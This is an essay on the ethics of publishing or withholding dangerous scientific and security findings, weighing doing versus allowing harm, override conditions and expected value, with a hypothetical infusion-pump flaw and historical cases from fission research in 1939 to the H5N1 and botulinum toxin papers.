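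Other philosophers deny that enabling harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such views. Samuel Rickless holds that removing a barrier to an existing threat is a way of allowing harm. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved, but thinks they are normally no worse than letting people die. Marta could try to use either view by arguing that the extortionist's ignorance was protecting the patients and that she only removed it.

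This excuse works only if the attack was already under way, as the cart was already rolling. Rickless himself accepts that someone who opens the trapdoor of a gallows does harm, because nothing threatened the man on it until then. If the extortionist was already trying to break into ventilators, Marta's excuse has some force. If her paper gave him the idea as well as the method, she created the threat.

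*Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, based partly on cases where people reasonably rely on a barrier staying in place. Hospitals would be in that position if Marta had promised them a month to make repairs and then published after a week. They would have a complaint against her that they could not make against Owen.

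Non-philosophers also seem to recognise a middle category between doing and allowing harm. In experiments, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland found that they treat removing a barrier as distinct from both. Woollard adds that people are more likely to say Sue does harm by removing the rock if she knows that Bill will be badly hurt and could easily leave the rock in place. These results concern physical barriers, so they are only indirect evidence about publishing, but they fit how people argue about dangerous papers. Whether a scientist "caused" an attack often seems to depend on how much she knew and how easily she could have left the method out.

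### Silence that does more than allow harm

Owen did not create the flaw or stop anyone else from reporting it. Many people who keep quiet about a danger have caused it or kept others from reporting it.

Suppose first that the manufacturer knows about the flaw and says nothing. In a similar case that philosophers discuss, a woman has put poison in a teapot, and the man who drinks from it every afternoon will die unless she warns him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna holds that her silence would be neither an ordinary case of doing harm nor an ordinary case of allowing it. If she could either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, she would have to warn him, although someone who had not poisoned anybody should save the five. But she could not run over an innocent person on the way to deliver the warning, even if five people were about to drink the tea.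 So her duty to warn is stronger than a bystander's, but it does not entitle her to kill anyone. The manufacturer is less guilty than a poisoner if the flaw was an honest mistake, but it still created the danger, and by staying silent it would let people die from something it did.

A company may also silence someone else, as Apotex tried to do when it threatened Nancy Olivieri over her warnings about its drug. Woollard describes a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope with only a parked car to protect him. Bob drives the car away, and Victor dies. Woollard thinks Bob allows the death if the car is his own, but does harm if it is Victor's. Barry would say that Bob enables the death either way, but agrees that it is worse to take Victor's car. Hanser likewise thinks that preventing a rescue is worse than letting someone die if the person who prevents it does not own the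 means of rescue.

By these standards, a company that suppresses a researcher's warning does more than Owen did, because it removes protection that somebody else was willing to give. A company that created the flaw, knew about it and then threatened the only person trying to warn patients could not defend itself by saying it had merely kept quiet, and it might well have acted worse than Marta.

### Does the difference matter at all?

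Consequentialists would say that none of this matters, since two patients die in either case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they generally hold that everyone has reason to bring about good states of affairs, regardless of whose action produces them. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels argues that killing and letting die are morally equivalent, and warns that contrary intuitions may reflect prejudice, selfishness or cultural conditioning. His warning is fair when applied to disclosure. Investigators can trace an attack to Marta's paper but may never learn that Owen knew about the flaw, so the belief that silence is less serious suits anyone who would rather not get involved.

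There is also evidence that people's choices between risky options depend on how the options are described. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22% chose it. Perhaps publishing seems worse than silence only because people count the deaths it leads to as losses, and the deaths a warning would have prevented as missed gains.

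Frances Kamm replies with a case in which you are driving five healthy people to hospital for an injection that will protect them from a coming plague of poisonous snakes. You can arrive in time only by running over someone in the road. All six are healthy now, so all six face a loss, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one. This shows that the distinction between doing and allowing is not just an effect of wording, though it does not show how much weight enabling should have.

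Jonathan Bennett reaches the consequentialist's conclusion by a different argument. He thinks doing harm differs from allowing it only in how many of the person's available actions would have led to the harm. Almost anything Marta could have done instead of publishing would have spared her victims, while almost nothing Owen could have done except report the flaw would have protected his. Bennett thinks this difference has no moral importance. Harms people do are usually easier to avoid than harms they allow, which he thinks explains why doing harm seems worse. Here both harms were easy to avoid, so on his view neither person acted worse than the other.

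Deontologists answer that the distinction protects people's authority over their own lives. Quinn argued that if others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this does not explain why rights against harm should take priority over rights to help. Woollard answers that people need protection both from others harming what belongs to them and from a morality that requires them to put their bodies and belongings at everyone else's service. Patients therefore have a strong claim against anyone arming their attackers, but only a limited claim on the time of engineers who might discover flaws.

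This is a good reason not to make every engineer search for flaws, but a poor excuse for Owen, who only had to send an email. The same is true of another defence of the distinction, in Woollard's *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*. She argues that people cannot consider every harmful consequence of what they do, so morality requires them to respond to those they can easily notice. That would excuse someone who never learned about the flaw, but not Owen, who knew about it.

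The deontologist also has to avoid ruling out too much. Any publication might lead to unforeseeable deaths in the distant future, so if doing harm is especially hard to justify, scientists might seem to have a duty to publish nothing, and everyone else a duty to do as little as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Charlotte Unruh's reply that the moral difference depends on whether an act raises anyone's risk, as judged beforehand. This is a sensible test, because Marta could have said whose risk her paper increased, which nobody could do for an ordinary paper on ventilator design.

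Consequentialists and deontologists will often reach the same verdict. If silence would leave hundreds of patients exposed, publishing a full method might help kill one or two, and there is no safer way to reach those who need it, Ross could favour publishing as readily as a consequentialist would. The two sides disagree when the expected deaths are close, as when Marta could save three patients by publishing but two other people would die. A consequentialist would tell her to publish, but a deontologist could reasonably say that saving one extra life is not enough to justify giving an extortionist the means to kill.

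## When does protecting life override disclosure?

Protecting life can be a reason to disclose a finding or to withhold it, so putting life first does not settle what to publish. Nancy Olivieri spoke out about a risk to her patients' livers to protect their lives, and a virologist may withhold a method for the same purpose. Both reasons can apply to a single finding. For example, doctors may need to know about a toxin, but publishing its genetic sequence would help a poisoner.

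A discoverer has to consider each part of a finding separately and ask whether publishing it or keeping it secret would endanger more people. The duty to protect life overrides a duty to disclose only when the discoverer would otherwise owe someone the information and withholding it would protect people. It can also override a duty of secrecy, such as the confidentiality that the therapists in the Tarasoff case owed their patient.

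The duty to protect life also cannot override disclosure regardless of how small the risk is. Rawls ranked his principles of justice in a strict order, so that no improvement in how a society shares its benefits could justify violating a basic right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Ross could reply that a massive benefit for the worst-off people might well justify a trivial violation. A rule that any risk to life outweighs every reason to publish would be just as rigid. It would forbid almost every chemistry paper, because almost all of them slightly raise the chance that someone will die.

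### Conditions for overriding a duty

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two American ethicists, offer a way to tell a justified override from an excuse. Their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* adopts Ross's idea of a prima facie duty and organises medical ethics around respect for autonomy (people's right to make their own decisions), non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. None of these always takes priority, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* (2021) explains. Beauchamp and Childress think that someone may infringe one prima facie norm for the sake of another only under six conditions:

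- better reasons: the reasons for acting on the overriding norm are better than the reasons for keeping to the other one;
- prospect of success: the infringement has a realistic chance of achieving its aim;
- no preferable alternative: nothing morally better would achieve the same aim;
- least infringement: the person infringes the norm no more than the aim requires;
- minimised bad effects: the person does as much as possible to limit the harm that the infringement causes;
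- impartiality: the person treats everyone affected impartially.

Several of these resemble the tests that article 4 of the Covenant sets for states, but they also apply to a scientist or company deciding what to do with their own finding.

The better reason to withhold a finding is normally that publishing it would put lives at serious risk. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, regard free inquiry as a human right and universities as the institutions that embody it. They think the right to life can override the right to free inquiry, so a scientist's duty to share her findings may give way during a war or a pandemic, or when a terrorist attack is a real possibility. A government's other interests are not enough. In their example, Australian academics may publish research on politics in China or Indonesia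 even if it damages diplomatic relations and trade. Anyone who wants to censor a biology project has to show in detail that terrorists are likely to misuse its results, not just that biology is dangerous. They could do this by showing, for example, that the results include a deadly pathogen that spreads easily and would be simple to turn into a weapon.

Forge's view makes withholding easier to justify. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, he argues that a good use of risky research counts in its favour only if it prevents harm, and he gives the freedom to do research no special value. This is too strict, because a mathematician who has promised her colleagues a proof owes it to them even if nobody's safety depends on it. If reasons unrelated to preventing harm counted for nothing, even the slightest danger would override them.

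Withholding a finding must also have a realistic chance of protecting someone. Ian Ramshaw, an Australian scientist, objected that it was too late for censorship because so much dangerous biology was already in print. Miller and Selgelid answer that future papers may be more dangerous than anything published so far. They add that scattered results are less useful to a terrorist than a book that collects them and explains what weapons they could produce. Ramshaw's objection is stronger when the same result is already public, because withholding a second copy protects hardly anyone.

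A biologist also achieves little by removing the methods from her article if others can reconstruct them from data she has already posted. Bezuidenhout and Morrison (2016), in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, point out that debates about dual use concentrate on journal articles, although scientists now share much of their data in other ways. The laboratories in the publicly funded Human Genome Project agreed to post every sequence longer than 1,000 base pairs (the units of DNA) publicly online within 24 hours. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, asks the scientists it supports to manage the risk of misuse, but also to share their data with as few restrictions as possible.

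Before withholding anything, a discoverer should look for an alternative that avoids the conflict. Steve Clarke, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's volume, warns that people who call a decision a dilemma tend to consider only two options. Miller and Selgelid suggest licensing the laboratories that use dangerous techniques and the machines that make DNA. This would reduce terrorists' opportunities without hiding anything from scientists.

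The best time to look for alternatives is before anyone has a dangerous result. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) reproduces seven criteria that American health officials published in 2013 for funding experiments like those on H5N1. One was that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same scientific question. Another was that the researchers expected to share the results widely to benefit global health. An experiment whose results would be too dangerous to share would rightly fail the sharing criterion, because secrecy would remove much of the benefit meant to justify the risk.

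A discoverer who must withhold something should withhold only as much as is needed to prevent the harm. Miller and Selgelid distinguish findings that someone could use directly to do harm from those that would need much more research first, and they think the directly usable ones might need censoring. They would still let scientists with security clearance see enough to check the results. Leaving out the methods is often enough, unless any expert could work them out from the result. Miller and Selgelid imagine a researcher who finds an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. They would have the researcher tell only the scientists who could develop a vaccine or treatment, in confidence, until one was widely available.

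Even justified withholding has bad effects, but the discoverer can often reduce them. She can say openly that her paper is incomplete, so that nobody wastes a year trying to reproduce the result from it. She can leave a full copy with someone trustworthy, so that the method is not lost if she dies or changes jobs.

Impartiality is the condition that governments and companies are most likely to fail. During the Second World War, American censors restricted research on the medical use of penicillin to deprive Germany of the drug. The policy threatened to leave sick German civilians without a cure, though the censors might have argued that a healthier German army would kill more Allied soldiers. Williams-Jones complains that policymakers sometimes use the label "dual use" to justify broad restrictions without careful analysis, which protects institutions more than researchers or the public.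 A company can test its own impartiality by asking whether it would want the same secrecy if the dangerous flaw were in a competitor's product.

The conditions include no method for comparing the reasons on each side. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) objects that balancing principles requires a theory of what is good for people, and that Beauchamp and Childress have none. This objection is serious when lives must be weighed against scientific knowledge. It matters less when lives are at stake on both sides, as they often are with dangerous findings, because everyone agrees that death is normally a very great harm. The difficulty then is estimating how many people could die and how likely that is.

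### Precaution

Frida Kuhlau, a Swedish bioethicist, and her colleagues tried to work out how much responsibility for such dangers scientists can reasonably bear. In *Taking due care* (2008), they assessed six duties that others had proposed for life scientists:

- preventing bioterrorism;
- helping to respond to an attack;
- thinking about how their own research could do harm;
- keeping sensitive results to themselves;
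- controlling who can use dangerous materials;
- reporting suspicious work by others.

Kuhlau and colleagues concluded that life scientists are not responsible for preventing bioterrorism or responding to it. They found it more reasonable, though not unconditionally, to expect scientists to consider the implications of their work, report activities of concern, and protect access to sensitive material, technology and knowledge. According to The Ethics Blog, Kuhlau's later dissertation adds that researchers should be prepared to sometimes limit the spread of their results.

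Kuhlau and colleagues confined these duties to harm that is foreseeable and highly probable. That standard is fair for blaming a scientist but too high for deciding what to publish. It would let scientists ignore a 2% chance of a pandemic, which would be reckless.

In a later paper they proposed a precautionary principle, which sets a lower standard. When there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate life science threatens human health and security, the scientific community must take precautions that "meet the concern". Clarke finds this too vague and considers three readings. It may mean only that serious risks need serious remedies, which an ordinary comparison of risks and benefits would already show. It may be a reminder to include such risks in the comparison, in which case he wants evidence that scientists leave them out. Or it may forbid research until scientists have dealt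 with every concern, however great the benefits. He objects that this last reading would lead to contradictory advice, because not doing the research can also be dangerous. If nobody develops a vaccine for fear of misuse, people go on dying of the disease.

Clarke has doubts about the reminder, but reports in a footnote Douglas's suggestion that it is worth giving because many scientists have traditionally denied responsibility for how others use their knowledge. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* also objects, however, that the precautionary principle gives scientists little guidance. It proposes instead dividing the responsibility between scientists, who are prone to mistakes when they weigh risks against benefits, and others who can weigh them with less bias. Bioethicists still appeal to the principle, as *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2026) does.

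The principle gives better guidance about when to pause than about what to do afterwards. A credible concern is a good reason to delay publication for a few weeks while experts investigate, but a poor reason for permanent secrecy. The longer the discoverer withholds a finding, the better her evidence of danger should be. Precaution also applies to keeping quiet, so someone with a credible concern that a machine could kill its users should not wait for proof before telling them.

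### Expected value

In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, Douglas examines a more exact method, which is to make the choice with the highest expected value. To find the expected value of a choice, one lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds up the results.

In his example, a scientist is deciding whether to investigate how a flu virus could spread through the air between people. If she goes ahead, there is a 50% chance that her work leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance that terrorists use it to kill 100,000 people. There is a 47.5% chance of the vaccine alone, a 2.5% chance of the attack alone, a 2.5% chance of both and a 47.5% chance of neither. Adding these up gives the same answer as a shorter calculation:

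0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500

The project's expected loss is 2,500 lives, so she should not start it. She could use the same calculation to decide whether to publish. If somebody else might make the discovery anyway, she would have to compare the expected loss of life if she publishes with the expected loss if she does not.

The answer depends heavily on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows. If it were 2% instead of 5%, the project would save 500 lives on average and would be justified under this method. No intelligence agency could reliably distinguish between those two probabilities. Douglas acknowledges this problem, and also that people's estimates may be biased and that careful calculation takes time and money. He suggests treating expected value as an imperfect guide, or using simple rules for ordinary cases and calculating only in hard ones. A cautious person might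 also reject a gamble whose good and bad outcomes balance exactly, to avoid any chance of disaster.

Deontologists mainly object that expected value depends only on outcomes and their probabilities. It ignores whether the scientist would be arming a killer or failing to stop one, and whether she has promised anybody anything. Douglas replies that the method could give extra weight to some outcomes, such as harms the scientist intends. That would usefully make her assumptions explicit, but the weights would then decide the close cases, and expected-value theory provides no way to set them.

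### Thresholds

Threshold deontologists start from duties and let results override them only when a great deal is at stake. One might hold, for example, that nobody may publish a working method for killing people unless a very large number will die if it stays unpublished. The threshold for breaking a promise to publish would be much lower. Ross treated promises in much this way, though he never said how much better the result of breaking one had to be.

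A threshold prevents the most extreme results of an absolute rule, which would require a scientist to let a million people die rather than help kill one. It does not remove the paradox of deontology, in which a theory that condemns killing so strongly may forbid one killing that would prevent two others. Below the threshold, a deontologist still has to defend that prohibition, for example with Quinn's argument that people have authority over their own lives.

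The main objection to a threshold is that any particular number seems arbitrary. If it were 1,000 lives, a scientist could publish a killing method to save 1,000 people but not to save 999. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander also pointed out that someone one life short of the threshold could reach it by luring another person into danger, and would then be permitted to save the whole group.

Threshold deontologists can answer that the boundary is vague. No exact height separates hills from mountains, but Everest is a mountain. Similarly, one extra life is plainly too few to override the duty, and a million is plainly enough. This makes the view more believable, but it does little to help someone whose decision might save 50 people or 500.

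A sensible discoverer would use both approaches. Rough estimates of the deaths that could result from publishing and from withholding can show which dangers are worth worrying about. The duty not to arm killers gives her a reason to publish a method only if she expects the lives saved to far exceed the lives lost. She may not have to choose between the approaches if she can release the useful part of a finding without the dangerous part.

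### A flaw in a hospital pump

Suppose Ines, a security researcher, finds a flaw in an infusion pump, a bedside machine that delivers drugs into hospital patients' veins. An attacker anywhere in the world could use the flaw to give fatal overdoses. The manufacturer needs 90 days to write, test and install a fix. Until then, hospitals can protect patients by disconnecting the pumps from the network. The pumps would still work, but nurses would have to set every dose by hand. Ines has promised her funder that she will publish her research.

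She may withhold the method for 90 days. Publishing it now would endanger patients in every hospital that had not yet disconnected its pumps, while waiting would delay her funder and other researchers by only three months. The delay will probably protect patients, because the repair will remove the flaw. She can give the manufacturer the details privately and let a few independent engineers check them, so that she breaks her promise as little as possible and limits the harm to science. To be impartial, she should give this manufacturer no more time than she would give any other that needed 90 days.

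Ines may not withhold the warning. Disconnecting the pumps protects patients even from an attacker who already knows about the flaw, and hospitals will not do it unless somebody tells them why. This outweighs the best argument for silence, which is that a warning would tell attackers where to look. A warning might also embarrass the manufacturer and create more work for nurses, but neither is a good enough reason to leave patients open to a fatal overdose. Ines should make sure that hospitals hear about the flaw immediately, from her or from the regulator. She will probably have to warn the public soon afterwards, since thousands of hospital staff are unlikely to keep a secret.

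### If someone else might find the flaw

Suppose the repair will take three months, and each month there is a 5% chance that someone else will discover the flaw. The chance that nobody discovers it in that time is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance that someone will. Withholding the method is still worthwhile, because publishing would give it to every attacker at once.

Some invented numbers show why the possibility of rediscovery strengthens the case for a warning. Suppose, pessimistically, that anyone who rediscovers the flaw will use it for one attack. The attack would kill 20 patients if hospitals had no warning, and two if they did, because a few hospitals would be slow to act. Suppose also that a warning would raise the monthly chance of rediscovery from 5% to 10%, and that nurses' mistakes in setting doses by hand would cause an average of 0.5 deaths.

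| What Ines does | Chance of an attack within 90 days | Deaths if there is an attack | Deaths from doses set by hand | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells only the manufacturer | 14.3% | 20 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Tells the manufacturer and warns hospitals | 27.1% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Publishes everything at once | 100% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Warning hospitals while withholding the method is the safest choice. Telling only the manufacturer is the worst of the three because it leaves every pump connected, though it may look responsible. The order of the two worse options depends on the guesses. If an attack after a warning would kill three patients instead of two, publishing everything would be the worst. The case for the warning depends less on them, because even if the warning made an attack certain, Ines would expect 2.5 deaths, fewer than if only the manufacturer knew.

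A deontologist can reach the same verdict without relying on the totals. Ines would give killers the means to attack if she published the method, and she would fail to make an easy rescue if she kept quiet. She avoids both by warning the hospitals and withholding the method.

The risk of rediscovery also limits how long she can withhold the method. At 5% a month, the cumulative risk reaches 46% after a year and 71% after two. If the repair took two years, someone else would probably find the method first, and hospitals would do better to replace the pumps.

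### If hospitals can do nothing

Now suppose the pumps work only when connected, and hospitals have no other pumps. A warning would still help attackers but would no longer protect patients. With the same numbers, the warning would raise expected deaths from 2.9 to 5.4. Ines may therefore withhold both the public warning and the method until the repair is ready. She must still tell the manufacturer, and she should tell the regulator, which can make sure the repair is not delayed.

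Ines should ask a few people who run hospitals what they could do with a warning before she concludes that it would be useless. She is unlikely to know all the options herself. Nurses might be able to watch patients more closely, surgeons could postpone non-urgent operations, and hospital engineers might be able to block suspicious traffic on the network.

Patients may have a claim to know about a danger even if they can do nothing to reduce it, because respect for autonomy means letting people decide which risks to take. But if hundreds of thousands of people use the pumps, about three expected deaths means a tiny risk for each of them compared with going without treatment, and hardly anyone who learned of it would refuse the pump. Patients would have a much stronger claim to know if the risk to each of them were large enough to change a reasonable person's decision. In that case, hospitals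 should at least tell patients who have a choice of treatment.

### If the manufacturer ignores her

Ines's main reason for waiting 90 days was to give the manufacturer time to repair the pumps. That reason no longer applies if the manufacturer does not reply or denies the flaw. Suppose she also promised the manufacturer 90 days of silence. Both sides presumably assumed that the manufacturer would use that time for the repair, so by Ross's reasoning about promises that have lost their point, she is probably free to speak sooner.

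The lack of a repair does not justify publishing the method, which remains as dangerous as before and may threaten more patients if the pumps are never repaired. She should tell the hospitals not to expect a repair, so that they can keep the pumps disconnected or buy others. As with the insulin pump, a regulator or independent engineers could watch a private demonstration and then confirm the flaw publicly. Hospitals that stop buying the pumps are likely to put more pressure on the manufacturer than a published attack would, without helping anyone who wants to kill patients.

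She would be justified in publishing the full method only if attackers already had it, or if the people protecting hospitals needed it and she had no practical way to reach them privately. In either case, withholding it would do little to protect patients. If attacks begin, she should immediately give hospitals whatever they need to recognise and stop them, even if some of it reveals how the method works.

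### What the discoverer still owes

If Ines withholds the method for good reasons, she has not wronged her funder or the researchers waiting for her results. She still owes them amends, as Ross thought people do when they rightly break a promise. She owes these only because her duty to publish still exists after the duty to protect life has overridden it.

What Ines owes depends on the purpose of her promise to publish. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind argue that every promise has a point, which is a reason to do the promised thing for the other person's sake even without the promise. They use this idea to explain the duties that remain after someone breaks a promise. The point of promising to publish is presumably to let other people learn from the research, check it and use it. Ines should therefore make as much of that possible as she safely can, and an apology alone would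 not be enough.

The researcher owes everyone at risk a general warning. In the original case, she should give it at once. If she has had to delay it because hospitals could do nothing, she should give it as soon as it would no longer put the people at risk in more danger. She should also tell other researchers that her published work is incomplete and roughly why, unless that would reveal the method.

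A researcher who withholds a dangerous method should set a date for reviewing the decision. Otherwise the secrecy tends to continue because nobody has a reason to end it, even after the danger has passed or someone else has published the method. At the review, whoever wants to keep the method secret should have to justify it again using current evidence. It would help to include someone who does not benefit from the secrecy.

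A scientist who withholds a dangerous method should publish it once the danger has passed. For a flaw in a hospital pump, that would be when nearly all hospitals have installed the repair. For Miller and Selgelid's imaginary microbe, it would be when the vaccine or treatment is widely available. Some dangers may last for decades, as with a toxin that has no antidote. Scientists would then still owe approved researchers access to the method, and owe everyone else regular reviews of whether to keep withholding it.

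Withholding may also turn out to have been a mistake. Suppose attackers had known about the flaw all along, and a hospital would have caught them if Ines had published the method. Ross distinguishes the right act from the act someone can reasonably think right on the available evidence. He would say that publishing was the right act, but that she is not to blame for withholding if she had good reason to think it her duty. She should still explain her decision to the victims and help investigators with what she knows.

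People who lose out because a finding is kept secret, sometimes including the discoverer, should get credit or compensation. If a regulator orders a researcher to wait and someone else publishes the same flaw first, she may lose the recognition and perhaps a job that depended on it. The regulator could easily prevent this by keeping a dated copy of her report and later confirming that she found the flaw first. If she chose to wait, she has less claim to compensation, but a journal could still recognise her earlier date.

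The manufacturer sold the faulty pump, so it should normally compensate hospitals for nurses' extra hours and any patients harmed by mistakes in setting doses by hand. It is harder to say who should pay when a government suppresses a finding and people die because they did not know about it. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, raised a similar question in 2013 during the dispute over H5N1. He asked who would be responsible if an engineered virus escaped, and who would receive compensation. Shinomiya and colleagues report that there was no consensus. If a government kept a finding secret for everyone's benefit, it would be fair for taxpayers to compensate the few who suffered for it, even if the decision was right.

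## Has withholding dangerous findings protected anyone?

Withholding a finding can be justified only if it has a realistic chance of protecting someone. It is hard to establish whether withholding has ever done so, because a prevented attack leaves no trace. If a laboratory hides a method and nobody uses it, the secrecy may have stopped an attacker, or there may have been no attacker to stop. Findings that were kept completely secret are also missing from the record, so nobody can count them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that after an alarming virus experiment in 2001, stories circulated about other researchers who had thrown out their virus stocks after a worrying result and published nothing.

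Historians can better judge whether withholding a finding protected anyone when they can later read the other side's papers and see what it didn't know. They have been able to do this at least once, with research on the atomic bomb.

### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Early in 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had feared such a discovery for years. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the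 time.

*Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history by Weart, describes what happened when Szilard tried again. By March 1939, groups in Paris and at Columbia University in New York had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Paris group, led by Frédéric Joliot, published this at once, but neither group had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each split released. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, had answered Szilard's first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" He thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept a majority decision, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers.

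Szilard and his friends then proposed a pact. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

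Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he strongly doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. If others published first, he might lose the credit and the money he needed for research on nuclear power. Misleading news reports from America also suggested that the secret was already out. On 22 April 1939 his group published its estimate of the number of neutrons, and the Columbia group gave up on secrecy too.

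The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German scientists sent their government two separate letters about it, and Weart traces the start of officially supported research in Germany and Britain, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to the estimate's publication. So publishing a dangerous result can prompt rivals to start their own research. But the pact might not have kept Germany ignorant for long, since German chemists had helped to discover fission and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves.

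The second attempt at secrecy went better. By the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could be useful for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. Later that year German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

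This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that withholding a finding protected people, because a captured German report records the mistake that the American figure would have exposed. It is not proof, since the Germans might not have trusted the figure, and even with a working reactor they would have needed an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb. The secrecy also misled allies: French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 brought plans to use deuterium, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

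Szilard's informal requests did not stop every leak. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, which turned out to offer the easiest route to a bomb. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step towards that element without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Without government involvement, his committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers.

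Breit also expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. According to APS News (2024), the papers that the *Physical Review* held back included one on plutonium by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues, submitted in January 1941. When the journal's editor, John Tate, was ready to print such papers, he sent a list of 18 to the president of the American Physical Society and gave him a chance to stop them.

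These physicists had advantages few later scientists have had. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. By June 1940 the German army was overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

### Three virus papers

Biologists have rarely tried anything similar. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues reported that mousepox, a relative of smallpox, killed even vaccinated mice after they altered it. Critics feared that somebody could do the same to smallpox, which kills about 30% of the people it infects. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another laboratory might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts later credited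 the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Other scientists at the same institution thought the result had been predictable. If they were right, the experiment was unnecessary, and hiding it would not have protected anyone from a skilled attacker.

In 2005 the American biosecurity board voted unanimously in favor of publishing a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed at least 50 million people. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (2022), Evans, Selgelid and Simpson treat his remark as a warning about leaving such decisions to scientists and editors, who usually know little about security and whose careers and profits depend on publication.

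No known attack has used either paper, but this is only weak evidence that secrecy would have been pointless. A paper that created a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack every year would be far too dangerous to publish, yet the chance of getting through 20 years without such an attack would still be about 82% (0.99^20).

The board advised secrecy for two papers on H5N1 bird flu, then changed its mind. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, describes how its members spent hundreds of hours on the manuscripts before advising, on 20 December 2011, against printing the methods. At the end of March 2012, after considering the views of the Dutch and Japanese governments, they approved Yoshihiro Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously, but Ron Fouchier's by only 12 votes to 6.

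The attempt at secrecy lasted only a few months, and it began after Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The public argument about whether to publish also did harm, because attackers can learn from such a dispute which experiments frighten experts most. Ehrlich, a retired judge, thinks someone should have noticed the danger when the researchers were planning the work, since it plainly belonged to categories of experiment that official reports had already marked for scrutiny.

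The benefits of publishing were as hard to demonstrate as the risks, and when the board voted, neither side could show that the papers had saved any lives or would cost any. Supporters said that health workers could watch for the same mutations in wild birds, and that the results would help companies make vaccines. Evans replied that a pandemic virus might arise through different mutations, and that in other studies the same mutations had different and sometimes opposite effects. Manufacturers also could not produce enough vaccine for a pandemic, whatever they learned from the ferret experiments.

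### The botulinum toxin

In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and in the team's tests the available antitoxins did not work against this one. At Arnon's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* (2013) that they knew of no earlier life-science paper that had left something out for security reasons. The journal planned to add the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin, according to the health reporter Helen Branswell.

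Fouchier asked why the team had not waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything. The journal's editors answered that other scientists needed to know about the toxin promptly. Warning everyone while keeping the recipe from poisoners was a reasonable plan, but it depended on approved laboratories getting what they needed to work on a treatment, and for a long time they did not get it.

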